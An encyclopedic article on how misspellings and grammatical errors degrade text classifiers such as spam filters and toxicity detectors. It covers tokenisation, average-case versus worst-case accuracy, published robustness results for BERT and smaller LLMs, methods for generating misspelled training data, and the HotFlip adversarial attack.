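# Adversarial training of text classifiers against misspellings and grammatical errors

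## Text classifiers, noisy writing and adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Mail services use classifiers to filter spam, and websites use them to find abusive comments. Misspellings and grammatical errors make classifiers less accurate, often where the errors would barely slow a human reader. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for altered texts that fool a classifier, label them correctly, and train the classifier on them. The method was first used in image recognition, and most of the evidence that it works on language comes from texts with errors introduced by programs rather than people.

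### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A spam filter sorts messages into spam and wanted mail, a toxicity detector sorts comments into toxic and harmless, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews or posts into positive and negative. Each takes a string of characters, splits it into units and converts the units to numbers. In most modern systems the units are subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The classifier then outputs a probability for each category and chooses the most probable one as the label. For example, a spam filter might give "Claim your free prize today" a probability of 0.94 for spam and 0.06 for wanted mail, and so label it spam.

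The classifier learns from examples labelled by people. For each one, the training software computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability the classifier gives the correct label shrinks. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the message above is labelled spam, the loss is about 0.06, and if it is labelled wanted mail, the loss is about 2.8. The software calculates how a small change to each of the classifier's internal parameters would alter the average loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times. No step in this procedure refers to spelling. The classifier learns to treat "prize" as evidence of spam because the word appeared in messages labelled spam, but "przie" may never have appeared in the training examples.

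### Misspellings and grammatical errors

Researchers in natural language processing have no agreed definition of a misspelling, but a workable one is any written form of a word that departs from the standard spelling, whatever the reason. A grammatical error breaks a rule about how words combine. In "I recieved two parcel", "recieved" is a misspelling and "two parcel" is a grammatical error. The distinction is less clear when a typing mistake produces another real word. If someone types "form" for "from", a dictionary check misses the mistake and the sentence becomes ungrammatical.

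Programs that generate misspellings mostly use a few types of character edits. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Sperduti and Moreo (2025), illustrates them with the word "misspell".

| Edit | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two adjacent letters | mispsell |
| Drop | removes a letter | mispell |
| Insert | adds a letter | missprell |
| Neighbouring key | adds a character from a nearby key | mi9sspell |

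Usage varies a little, and other researchers use the neighbouring-key edit to replace a letter instead of adding one, as in "shpuld" for "should".

These small edits can produce a very large number of variants. Swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter or inserting one of the 26 letters can turn "misspell" into 237 different strings. A sentence of ten eight-letter words, with at most one edit per word, has more than 10²³ possible versions. No one can test them all, so anyone looking for the most damaging version has to search only some of them.

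### Where the errors come from

Misspellings can also be sorted by origin. Natural noise consists of errors and unusual spellings from people's real writing. Synthetic noise consists of errors that a program inserts into clean text, with edits like those in the table. Hybrid noise consists of real errors, recorded with their corrections, that a program inserts into other, clean text.

Sperduti and Moreo added the hybrid category themselves. They took the split between natural and synthetic noise from Belinkov and Bisk, who tested translation systems against misspellings in 2018. Belinkov and Bisk collected errors from sources such as Wikipedia edits and the corrected work of language learners, used a program to insert them into unrelated sentences, and called the result natural noise. A published result on "natural" errors may therefore be a result on hybrid ones, where the misspellings are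 ones people make but a program determines how often and where they appear.

The revised journal version of the survey, *Misspellings in natural language processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2026), adds that natural and synthetic errors differ in origin but not necessarily in form. For example, a tired typist could easily produce "mispsell". So if training on synthetic errors fails to help with real ones, the individual strings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is the mix of errors, including which words are misspelled, how often, and whether the same error recurs.

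There is little evidence on how common misspellings are in real text. Sperduti and Moreo report that no generally agreed rates exist, since the answer depends on the kind of text and on what counts as a misspelling. *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?* (Nguyen and Grieve, 2020) gives a rough idea from six months of comments in Reddit's busiest forums. For a list of 76 common misspellings, the wrong form made up 2.52% of occurrences in the forum where it was most frequent. For words with a neighbouring-key slip, the highest figure was 0.06%. These numbers are probably too low as an estimate of all errors, because the lists included only forms that appeared at least twenty times in both of the study's datasets. Still, they are far below the rates used in some experiments, which have corrupted as many as 40% of the words in a text.

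Natural errors are rare, which also explains why researchers rely heavily on synthetic ones. Collecting natural noise requires scanning large amounts of text and keeping the few passages that contain it. In 2025, Sperduti and Moreo knew of only one public research dataset built this way, which contained about 75,000 Reddit items and was meant to test translation, not classification.

### Accident, evasion and style

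Many misspellings are accidents of typing, haste or incomplete knowledge, but others are deliberate, and some of those are meant to fool classifiers. A spammer who writes "fr3e pr1ze" wants the filter to miss the words but the recipient to read them. Sperduti and Moreo describe the same tactic in abusive comments, where writers replace letters with similar-looking characters. They also describe "algospeak", a slang that online communities have developed to avoid automatic censorship. Deliberate misspellings work because people cope well with distorted words. For example, readers can follow text whose inner letters are in the wrong order as long as the first and last letters of each word stay in place.

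People often misspell words on purpose for reasons other than evasion, and sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups and situations, object to the terms "noise" and "error" altogether. Nguyen and Grieve argue that many unconventional spellings are deliberate choices rather than misspellings, made perhaps to sound intimate or to show where the writer comes from. Lengthened words such as "thaaaaanks" often mark emphasis, and earlier research had found them useful for detecting sentiment. A training method that makes "goooood" equivalent to "good" keeps the label "positive" but loses the emphasis.

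Readers react to such spellings. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, collected ratings from 217 people on pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word. On a scale from 0 (very informal) to 100 (very formal), "Oh how cool" averaged 50.4 and "Oh how cooool" 15.4. Participants judged the writer to be about 33 when the spelling was conventional and about 22 when it was not. Typos also made tweets seem less formal. "It will certainly help" scored 75.8 for formality, and "It will certianly help" 34.8. The participants saw both versions side by side with the word underlined and knew that the study was about spelling, so the gaps are probably larger than a casual reader would perceive, though their direction is hard to doubt.

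This objection does not justify leaving classifiers as they are. Nguyen and Grieve also complain that language technology built around "standard" writing works badly for many social groups, and a toxicity detector that makes mistakes on teenagers' habitual spelling is a fair example. The objection supports only the narrower conclusion that a classifier should be able to recognise the word behind an unusual spelling without necessarily discarding the spelling as information. A program also cannot simply separate accidental misspellings from deliberate ones beforehand. Nguyen and Rosseel sort their examples into likely intentional and likely accidental ones, but warn that nobody can establish a writer's intention from the text alone.

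### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example for a text classifier is a text that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though its meaning has not changed. The term comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adding a barely visible distortion to a picture could change a network's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a much faster way to compute such distortions, which made it practical to train networks on them.

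An attack uses the same loss as ordinary training, but it keeps the classifier's parameters fixed and changes the example to raise the loss, instead of changing the parameters to lower it.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the original and the altered picture as so similar that they look identical to the human eye. Text written in ordinary letters cannot be altered this way, because even a single swap is visible. Researchers on text therefore use a different condition, label preservation, which requires that a human reader still think the altered text deserves its original label. "This film was graet" meets this condition. Changing "not bad" to "now bad" replaces only one letter but arguably makes the text negative, in which case a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

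Whether a text is an adversarial example also depends on the classifier. The same misspelling may cause one classifier to make an error and leave another unaffected, and it may stop working once developers retrain the classifier it was made for.

### Average case and worst case

Developers usually judge a classifier by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test texts it labels correctly. To measure the effect of misspellings, most studies also test the classifier on misspelled copies of the same texts and report the difference in accuracy. The meaning of that difference depends on who chose the misspellings.

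The perturbation set of a text contains every altered version that a given attack or noise process may produce. One can draw a version from it at random, which gives an average-case accuracy. Or one can let an attacker choose. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker picks the worst version it can find in the perturbation set. Write f for the classifier, S(xᵢ) for the perturbation set of the i-th of n test texts, and yᵢ for that text's correct label. For a random draw from the set, and for an attacker who misses nothing, the two quantities are:

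$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr_{x' \sim S(x_i)}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i)\right]$$

The first formula gives a text partial credit for the versions the classifier labels correctly, while the second gives it no credit if even one version is mislabeled.

Suppose a test set has ten messages, each with twenty misspelled versions. The classifier labels nine of the originals correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. For eight of those nine, exactly one misspelled version fools it, and for the ninth, none does. It mislabels every version of the tenth message. If a program picks one misspelled version of each message at random, it picks the bad version of a vulnerable message one time in twenty, and accuracy averages (8 × 0.95 + 1) / 10, or 86%. Random typos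 therefore seem to do almost no harm. But an attacker who tries all twenty versions finds the bad one for each of the eight vulnerable messages, so the classifier still labels only the ninth message correctly, and its robust accuracy is 10%.

The words "it can find" in the definition also matter. Suppose the attacker has time to try only five of the twenty versions, chosen at random. It then finds the bad one in a quarter of the vulnerable messages, and the measured robust accuracy averages 70%, even though the classifier has not changed. A high robust accuracy can therefore reflect a good defence or a weak search, and it means little unless one knows how thoroughly the attacker searched.

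Gaps of this kind also occur in real classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial distortions about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. The 0% follows from the method, which searched for distortions that would make the network misclassify every digit, but the difference in size does not. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, random changes tend to cancel out because they raise a classifier's score in some places and lower it in others, whereas adversarial changes all push the score the same way. Typos behave similarly. A random typo will usually fall in a word that has little bearing on the label, whereas a spammer will deliberately misspell a telling word such as "prize".

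Whether average or worst-case accuracy matters more depends on who is writing. People who review a restaurant have no reason to fool a sentiment classifier, so its users need good average accuracy on the errors that reviewers make. Some people who write spam or toxic messages will try one spelling after another until a message gets through. Worst-case accuracy is a better guide to how spam filters and toxicity detectors perform against them, although even a determined spammer can seldom make the thousands of attempts that a laboratory attack can. Adversarial training uses worst-case examples, mostly made with synthetic noise. This leaves open whether training on the errors that fool a classifier makes it reliable on the text that people actually write online.

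## How misspellings lower a classifier's accuracy

Misspellings lower a classifier's accuracy mainly at the step where software splits a text into units and looks up a set of numbers for each one. The units may be whole words, subword tokens or single characters, and a misspelling such as "beuatiful" for "beautiful" affects each kind differently.

### From spelling to numbers

A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary, usually the words that occurred often enough in its training text. The vocabulary includes "beautiful" but not "beuatiful", so the software replaces the misspelling with one symbol that stands for every unknown word. The model receives this same symbol for "beuatiful", "horribel" and the name of an obscure village, with no information about their letters.

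A simple sentiment classifier can give each word a weight, add the weights to get a score s, and compute the probability of the label "positive" as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that in the review "A slow but beautiful film", "beautiful" has a weight of 2.0, "slow" has −1.2 and the other words have 0. The score is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. If the writer types "beuatiful", and the classifier gives unknown words a weight of 0, the score falls to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23, so the classifier labels the review negative. The same typo might not change the label of a longer review. If this one had also praised the "superb" acting, and "superb" had a weight of 1.8, the score with the typo would have been 0.6 and the label would still have been positive.

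Subword tokens mostly avoid the unknown-word symbol, because short pieces can form almost any string. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and the basis of many later classifiers, uses subword tokens. Its software takes the longest entry in its token list that matches the beginning of a word, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on to the end of the word. "Beautiful" is in the list, so it stays whole. The misspelling "beuatiful" has to be split, and depending on the list, the pieces might be "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful".

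When BERT splits a misspelled word into pieces, it uses vectors that it learned for those pieces from other words. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives examples of these splits. "Natuee", a typo for "nature", became "nat", "ue" and "e", and "drivibg" became "dr", "ib" and "g". The classifier therefore receives the vectors for "nat", "ue" and "e" instead of the vector for "nature". Four typos in one sentence of a film review also raised its length from 13 tokens to 17.

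Misspellings from real documents have the same effect. Sperduti and Moreo describe an experiment in which Benamar and colleagues (2022) took 100 misspelled words from each of three collections of French text and used two French versions of BERT to compare their tokens with those of the correct spellings. The average cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction, was 39% for medical texts, 27% for emails and 19% for legal texts.

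Some typos leave most of a word's tokens intact. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "robustnesss", which BERT splits into "robust", "ness" and "s", where only the last piece is new. Other typos break up the whole word, as when "inspird", typed for "inspire", becomes "ins", "pi" and "rd". In the paper's tests, inserted characters did the least harm and wrong keys did the most.

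A character-level model also receives a new sequence, but it resembles the old one. "Beuatiful" has the same letter as "beautiful" in seven of its nine positions. Many such models look for short runs of letters, and the misspelling keeps three of the seven three-letter runs in "beautiful": "tif", "ifu" and "ful". If the model has learned to recognise words partly from such runs, it may still produce numbers close to those for the correct spelling. However, it has to learn from longer sequences what a word-level model gets from a single lookup.

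The surrounding words can also help. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) examined pairs such as "form" and "from", which become indistinguishable if one ignores the order of the inner letters. They removed the word from its sentence and compared the probabilities BERT gave to the candidates. The correct word received the highest probability in about 97% of 2.5 million sentences. However, there were only a few candidates for each missing word, and the rest of each sentence was free of errors. Context is also less informative about the words that matter most for sentiment classification. "I am originally ___ New York" leaves little doubt about the missing word, but "beautiful" and "boring" fit equally well in "a ___ film".

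### Topic classifiers in 2007

Researchers who first measured the effect of misspellings found that it was small. Agarwal and colleagues (2007) used a program to insert, delete and substitute letters in two standard collections of texts, Reuters news articles and messages from online newsgroups. They tested two common kinds of classifier that relied on word counts. According to a summary in *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (2018), accuracy fell little or not at all even at 40% noise, which surprised Agarwal and colleagues.

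Their explanation, as Sperduti and Moreo report it, was that many of the corrupted words had little to do with the topic and that plenty of telling words remained. Suppose that each telling word in a text has a 40% chance of becoming unrecognisable, independently of the others. A text with a single telling word loses its only clue 40% of the time. An article on the grain trade might contain ten, such as "wheat", "harvest" and "tonnes", and it would lose all of them about once in 10,000 cases. Topic classification of long texts is thus an easy case, while a short comment whose toxicity depends on one insult is much closer to the text with a single telling word.

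Agarwal and colleagues also found that the classifiers did better on text with natural noise, including emails, text messages and call-centre logs, than on text with synthetic noise. People use abbreviations consistently and repeat their own errors, whereas random edits seldom produce the same string twice. If "recieved" appears often enough in the training texts, a word-level classifier can add it to its vocabulary and learn a weight for it like any other word.

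### BERT and its contemporaries

Tests on BERT gave very different results. Kumar and colleagues worked at a company building a chat system to screen job applicants, many of whom made typing errors on their phones. They used two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, IMDB and SST-2. In both the training and test texts, they replaced a fixed share of all characters with characters from neighbouring keys. They then fine-tuned BERT on the altered training texts, which means they trained the finished language model further on labelled examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of texts given a label that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts belonging to a label that receive it). The second column is an estimate, added here, of the share of words changed.

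| Characters replaced | Five-letter words with an error (estimate) | F1, IMDB | F1, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 56% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 22.5% | 72% | 0.41 | 0.49 |

When 10% of characters are changed, about as many words contain an error as in the harshest tests of 2007, yet the IMDB score fell by a third. IMDB reviews are fairly long and usually contain more than one word of praise or complaint, so the loss of such words cannot fully explain the drop. Another likely cause is that BERT adjusts the numbers representing each token according to the surrounding tokens. The fragments of a misspelled word therefore also affect the intact words around it, whereas a classifier based on word counts can ignore an unknown word.

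The lowest scores call for caution because guessing at random between two equally common labels would give an F1 of about 0.5, and a classifier trained on 25,000 reviews with the same kind of errors should do at least that well. Something other than lost information, perhaps a failure of the fine-tuning, may have contributed to the 0.41. Even the mildest noise setting also misspells roughly one five-letter word in eight, far more than the rates Nguyen and Grieve found on Reddit.

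Kumar and colleagues also tested whether splitting words differently would help, but on a sentence-similarity task rather than classification. Feeding BERT whole words instead of subword tokens lowered its score, since every misspelling then became the unknown-word symbol. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT scored 0.65 with subword tokens and 0.41 with whole words. However, BERT had learned its weights with subword tokens, and even on clean text it scored only 0.69 with whole words, against 0.89 with subword tokens. The experiment shows that one cannot change the units a trained model reads, but it gives little evidence of how a model trained on whole words from the start would compare.

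Kumar and colleagues chose characters at random. Sun and colleagues compared random words with words selected by their effect on the loss described in the previous section. For each token, they calculated how much a small change in its numbers would alter the loss. They called the words with the largest effect informative and those with the smallest uninformative. Then they put one to ten typos into each sentence and measured the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier.

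| Typos per sentence | In informative words | In random words | In uninformative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

One typo in the most informative word lowered accuracy more than ten typos in uninformative words. Elsewhere, the paper reports 70.3% accuracy after that one typo, which does not change the comparison. Pruthi and colleagues had already attacked sentiment classifiers with one-character edits in 2019.

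The random column is harder to interpret because the words were chosen at random but the typos apparently were not. The published procedure tries several typos in the chosen word, stops if one fools the classifier, and otherwise keeps the most damaging one. This would explain why ten typos lowered accuracy to 39.3%, below the 50% that guessing would achieve, which accidental typos should not be able to do. These figures therefore lie somewhere between the average case and the worst case. The attack on informative words levels off at 53% because it keeps returning to words it has already misspelled.

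Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. On average, participants noticed something wrong in about 19 of 100 sentences when five typos were in informative words, and in about 41 when the five were in uninformative words. The uninformative words were often very common ones such as "the" and "it", where a mistake is easy to notice. The typos that harm a classifier most may therefore be among those a hurried reader is most likely to overlook.

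Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested a wider range of models on accidental errors. They fine-tuned each model on clean text and altered only the test texts, usually making one change per text. Of the four models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet use subword tokens, while ELMo, which is older and smaller, computes a vector for each word from its characters. The two tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for and labeling the sentiment of film reviews. The scores for misspelled text are averages over seven kinds of character change.

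| Model | Questions, clean | Questions, misspelled | Sentiment, clean | Sentiment, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 74.6 | 92.2 | 74.8 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 76.0 | 94.0 | 75.6 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 76.1 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 76.4 |

ELMo was clearly the weakest of the four models on clean text but level with the best on misspelled text. This fits the account of tokenisation above but does not prove it, because ELMo also differs from the others in size, design and training. The other models keep most of their advantage on text with few errors, so the result is not a reason to choose ELMo for such text.

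Human readers coped far better. In a separate test, 20 people compared altered texts with the originals and judged 94% of the altered ones understandable and unchanged in meaning. That figure covers the character changes and a few mild changes to whole words, such as a wrong verb form. These grammatical errors lowered the classifiers' accuracy less than misspellings did.

Replacing words with common misspellings from a list on Wikipedia, a form of hybrid noise, was by far the most damaging of the seven changes. It lowered RoBERTa's score on questions from 93.1 to 60.5, while random edits left it between 76 and 81. The common misspellings may have done more harm because they affected more words, rather than because they are errors people really make. Random edits affected one word per text, whereas one of the paper's examples of common misspellings contains both "lenght" and "caostline". In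 Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, hybrid noise did less harm than synthetic noise.

The two sets of experiments on BERT also produced different estimates of the harm from a single error. Moradi and Samwald found that one random edit lowered BERT's accuracy on sentiment classification by about 15 points. Sun and colleagues found a loss of 7 points from one typo in a random word, even though their procedure could choose the most damaging typo. The versions of BERT and the test sets differed, but it is not obvious why that would double the loss. It is safe to say that BERT-type classifiers lose accuracy when words are misspelled, but the size of the loss from one accidental typo is much less certain.

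Abusive-language detectors have the same weakness. Röttger and colleagues (2021, summarised by Sperduti and Moreo) compiled tests for 29 kinds of hateful and harmless statement, five of which involved unusual spellings. They tested BERT and two commercial moderation systems, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. All three had difficulty with the unusual spellings, though Perspective did markedly better than the others.

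### Large language models

Instead of training a dedicated classifier, people now often give a large language model the text and a question, such as "Is this comment toxic?", and use its answer as the label. These models also use subword tokens, so a typo still breaks words into odd pieces. But they were trained on far more text than BERT, including much that contains natural noise, and may have learned what many of the odd pieces stand for.

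Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 openly available models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo families. They wrote a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of twelve languages. It picks long words more often than short ones and favours the middle and end of a word. It then makes one of the four usual character edits, but swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. It does not change numbers. On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences from this program natural, compared with about 5 of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard.

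The task closest to text classification was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed. The OLMo models, which were trained mostly on English, lost less than ten points even with seven typos for every ten words. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the intended meaning in simple classification tasks.

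The claim that classification holds up is well founded for occasional typos but doubtful for heavily garbled text. In the more detailed figures for one Gemma model, accuracy on four languages was 55.8% with one typo per ten words and 43.2% with seven. Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 22 points to 10. When errors from Wikipedia's edit history replaced the generated ones, accuracy at the highest rate was 38.8%. However, some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct.

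Tasks that require a chain of reasoning suffer at lower typo rates than classification does. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma models, which have had extra training in following instructions, fell from about 48% to 33% with four typos per ten words. This may be because a misread word early in a calculation spoils every later step, whereas a classifier has to get only one answer right. In translation, typos harmed the Gemma models' performance less when they translated out of English than when they translated into it. Neither result is much evidence of how typos affect a spam filter, and an average over all these tasks will exaggerate the harm that occasional typos do to classification.

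Zhao and colleagues nevertheless give only such averages for each language. The table shows the relative loss in score with one typo per ten words. A minus sign means the score rose slightly.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
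| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

English was the least affected language for Gemma and OLMo. For Qwen it ranked in the middle, behind French, German, Russian and Arabic, so describing English as consistently the most robust is an overstatement. Hindi was badly affected in all three model families. The amount of training text in each language probably explains only part of the pattern, since Russian is plentiful online and performance in Russian still fell 11.9% with Gemma and 15.8% with OLMo.

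Typos lowered the scores of larger models less in two of the families. The average drop over all tasks fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and OLMo showed a similar trend, while Qwen showed no clear one. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not make the models less sensitive to typos. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the drop either.

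A single typing error can garble a word more visibly in Japanese than in English. Most people type Japanese words in Roman letters, and software converts them into Japanese script. Someone who types "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") gets an unrelated string of characters with a stray "k" at the end. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated this process and tested eleven models on 384 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense and Japanese culture. They altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the four answer choices unchanged.

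Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions. It fell to 56.2% when the program swapped keystrokes and to 54.2% when it replaced them, and all eleven models lost accuracy in both conditions. Three milder errors made almost no difference: choosing the wrong word among several with the same pronunciation, typing English words while the conversion software was active, and using wide forms of letters and digits. The test itself may partly explain this, since the last two errors can change little in a question without English words or digits. The tasks also measure knowledge rather than text classification. A question about an eight-button game controller can still be answered when a typo garbles another word in it, but a comment may be toxic only because of the word that the typo garbles.

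None of the models in these two studies has more than about 20 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Misspellings may well affect larger models less. Sperduti and Moreo, in their study of scrambled words, cite work from 2023 in which GPT-4 could interpret text even when its letters were heavily scrambled. But the accuracy losses measured on BERT and the smaller language models remain relevant to the many organisations that filter large volumes of comments or mail with small models because they are cheap to run.

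## How misspelled training examples are made

Training a classifier on misspelled text requires misspelled examples with correct labels. Because natural errors are scarce, developers usually use a program to misspell clean, labeled texts and keep the original labels. Some programs choose edits at random, some imitate the errors people make, and some search for the edits that most worsen the predictions of the classifier being trained. The sentence "The ending is clever and moving", from an imaginary film review labeled "positive", can illustrate all three kinds.

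### Random edits

The simplest program takes a clean text and an error rate. For each word, it decides at random whether to apply a swap, drop, insertion or replacement. At a rate of 20% of words, it might produce "The endng is clever and moving". The developer adds this sentence to the training set with the label "positive". This is random-noise augmentation, because the procedure doesn't depend on the classifier.

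Other programs apply the rate to characters instead of words, which makes long words more likely to contain an error. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, 27% of three-letter words and 61% of nine-letter words will contain an error. Sperduti and Moreo also list two harsher edits. One shuffles all the inner letters of a word, turning "misspell" into "mpseisll", and the other shuffles every letter, turning it into "pseilmls".

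Random editing takes little computation and works on any text, but it often misses the words that matter. If 20% of words are edited, 64% of the altered copies of the example would leave both "clever" and "moving" intact, and a classifier that relies on those two words would learn little from them. Sperduti and Moreo also point out that such programs over-represent some types of misspelling, so the training set has a different mix of errors from the text the classifier will later receive. Making more copies does not solve this, because they all have the same skewed mix.

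### Confusion matrices

A developer can bring the mix closer to real errors with a character confusion matrix, a table with a row for each intended character and a column for each character that might appear instead. Each cell holds a probability, such as the chance that an intended "v" comes out as "b". Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, used such matrices to train programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in text. The method does not depend on the task, so it can also make training examples for text classifiers.

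Filling in the matrix requires sentences with errors and their corrected versions. A program aligns each pair using the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and counts how often each change occurs. The symbol ε stands for "no character", so an insertion is a change from ε to a letter, and a deletion is a change from a letter to ε.

The program misspells a word in three steps:

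1. It puts an ε before the first letter and after every letter, so that "clever" becomes "εcεlεeεvεeεrε".
2. For each of these thirteen symbols, it draws a replacement at random from the matching row of the matrix. Most symbols stay as they are.
3. It deletes every remaining ε and joins up the letters.

If one ε turns into an "e", "clever" may become "cleever". If the "v" turns into ε, it becomes "cleer", and if the "r" turns into a "t", it becomes "clevet". Even low probabilities add up over a whole word. If each gap had a 2% chance of gaining a letter, and each letter had a 2% chance of disappearing and a 2% chance of changing, about 32% of the copies of "clever" would contain at least one error.

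Namysl and colleagues built their main training matrix without real errors. They made insertions, deletions and substitutions equally likely and gave every letter the same chance of appearing. They did this because corrected texts are laborious to collect and developers seldom know in advance what errors will appear in a system's input. For testing, they used a matrix estimated from real errors made by software that converts scanned pages into text. When they also trained on this matrix for comparison, the results were at most slightly better, which suggests that the exact letter probabilities matter little, at least for scanning errors.

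A confusion matrix also leaves out much of what makes human errors predictable, because it treats each character separately. Writing "recieve" for "receive" is a common mistake, but the program can produce it only by making two rare changes in the right places. With the 2% probabilities above, that would happen less than once in 10,000 attempts. Sperduti and Moreo describe a richer model that can reduce this problem by estimating the chance of each wrong character from the whole word and its context. However, Edizel and colleagues (2019) built that model from Facebook's internal records of search queries, and few developers have such records.

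### Recorded misspellings

Hybrid noise copies whole misspellings that people have made, so it does not need to model individual characters. The program uses a list of words and their recorded misspellings, which researchers often compile from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. It looks up each word of a clean text and, if the list has an entry, replaces the word with one of its recorded misspellings. For example, if the list has "moveing" for "moving" but no entries for the other words, "The ending is clever and moving" becomes "The ending is clever and moveing".

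The gaps in the list are a serious limitation. According to Namysl and colleagues, a program that replaces every word it can find in such a list changes only 20–50% of the words in a text, depending on the language. Names, slang and new words are especially likely to be missing from the list, whereas a confusion matrix can alter any word.

Text made from a list of real misspellings can still be unrealistic. Namysl and colleagues built test sets from two such lists by replacing every word that had an entry, so the texts contained far more errors than people normally make. They also gave each of a word's recorded misspellings the same chance, so a common misspelling was no more likely to appear than one that a single person made once.

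Sperduti and Moreo describe a method used by Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who asked people to retype existing questions without correcting their mistakes. The retyped questions contain real typing errors at their real frequency, and researchers already have the correct answers. However, someone has to type every text, and people who copy a correct sentence may not make the spelling mistakes they would make in their own writing. Ravichander and colleagues were making a test set, which can be much smaller than a training set.

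### HotFlip: choosing letters by their effect on the loss

None of these generators uses the classifier. For adversarial training, the developer uses the classifier to find edits that it handles badly. The most direct way is to try every possible edit and measure the classifier's loss on each. The example sentence has 26 letters, and each could become any of 25 others, so there are 650 possible one-letter replacements. Running the classifier on every edit is practical for one short sentence but not for thousands of long reviews.

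Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of all these replacements at once. Their classifier reads text as single characters. The software represents each character as a list of zeros with a one in the position of the letter that is present. Replacing "v" with "b" therefore changes the entry for "v" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1. Ordinary training software can calculate, in a single backward pass through the classifier, how fast the loss J would change with each of these entries. If $x_{ij}^{(a)}$ is the entry for letter a at the j-th character of the i-th word, the estimated effect of replacing a with b is:

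$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives the example sentence a probability of 0.90 for "positive", which gives a loss of 0.11. The table shows four possible replacements, with invented scores.

| Replacement | Result | Gradient at new letter | Gradient at old letter | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
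| e → o | clover | 1.2 | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| v → b | cleber | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| m → n | noving | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| d → s | ensing | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

"Clover" has the highest estimate, but Ebrahimi and colleagues reject any edit that produces a known word, since it might change the meaning, so the program picks "cleber". The estimated loss for this edit is about 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16 for "positive". When the program runs the altered sentence through the classifier, the actual probability might be 0.35. The two differ because the formula treats the loss as rising in a straight line, which is accurate for tiny changes but not for replacing a whole letter. The estimate is still good enough here, because the classifier now labels the sentence negative.

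Changing a single letter is often not enough, so the full attack makes several changes, one after another, using a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising versions of the text, recalculates the gradients for each, adds another edit, and again keeps the best ten. The attack can also insert and delete letters. The formula treats each insertion or deletion as a series of replacements because all the later letters in the word move by one place.

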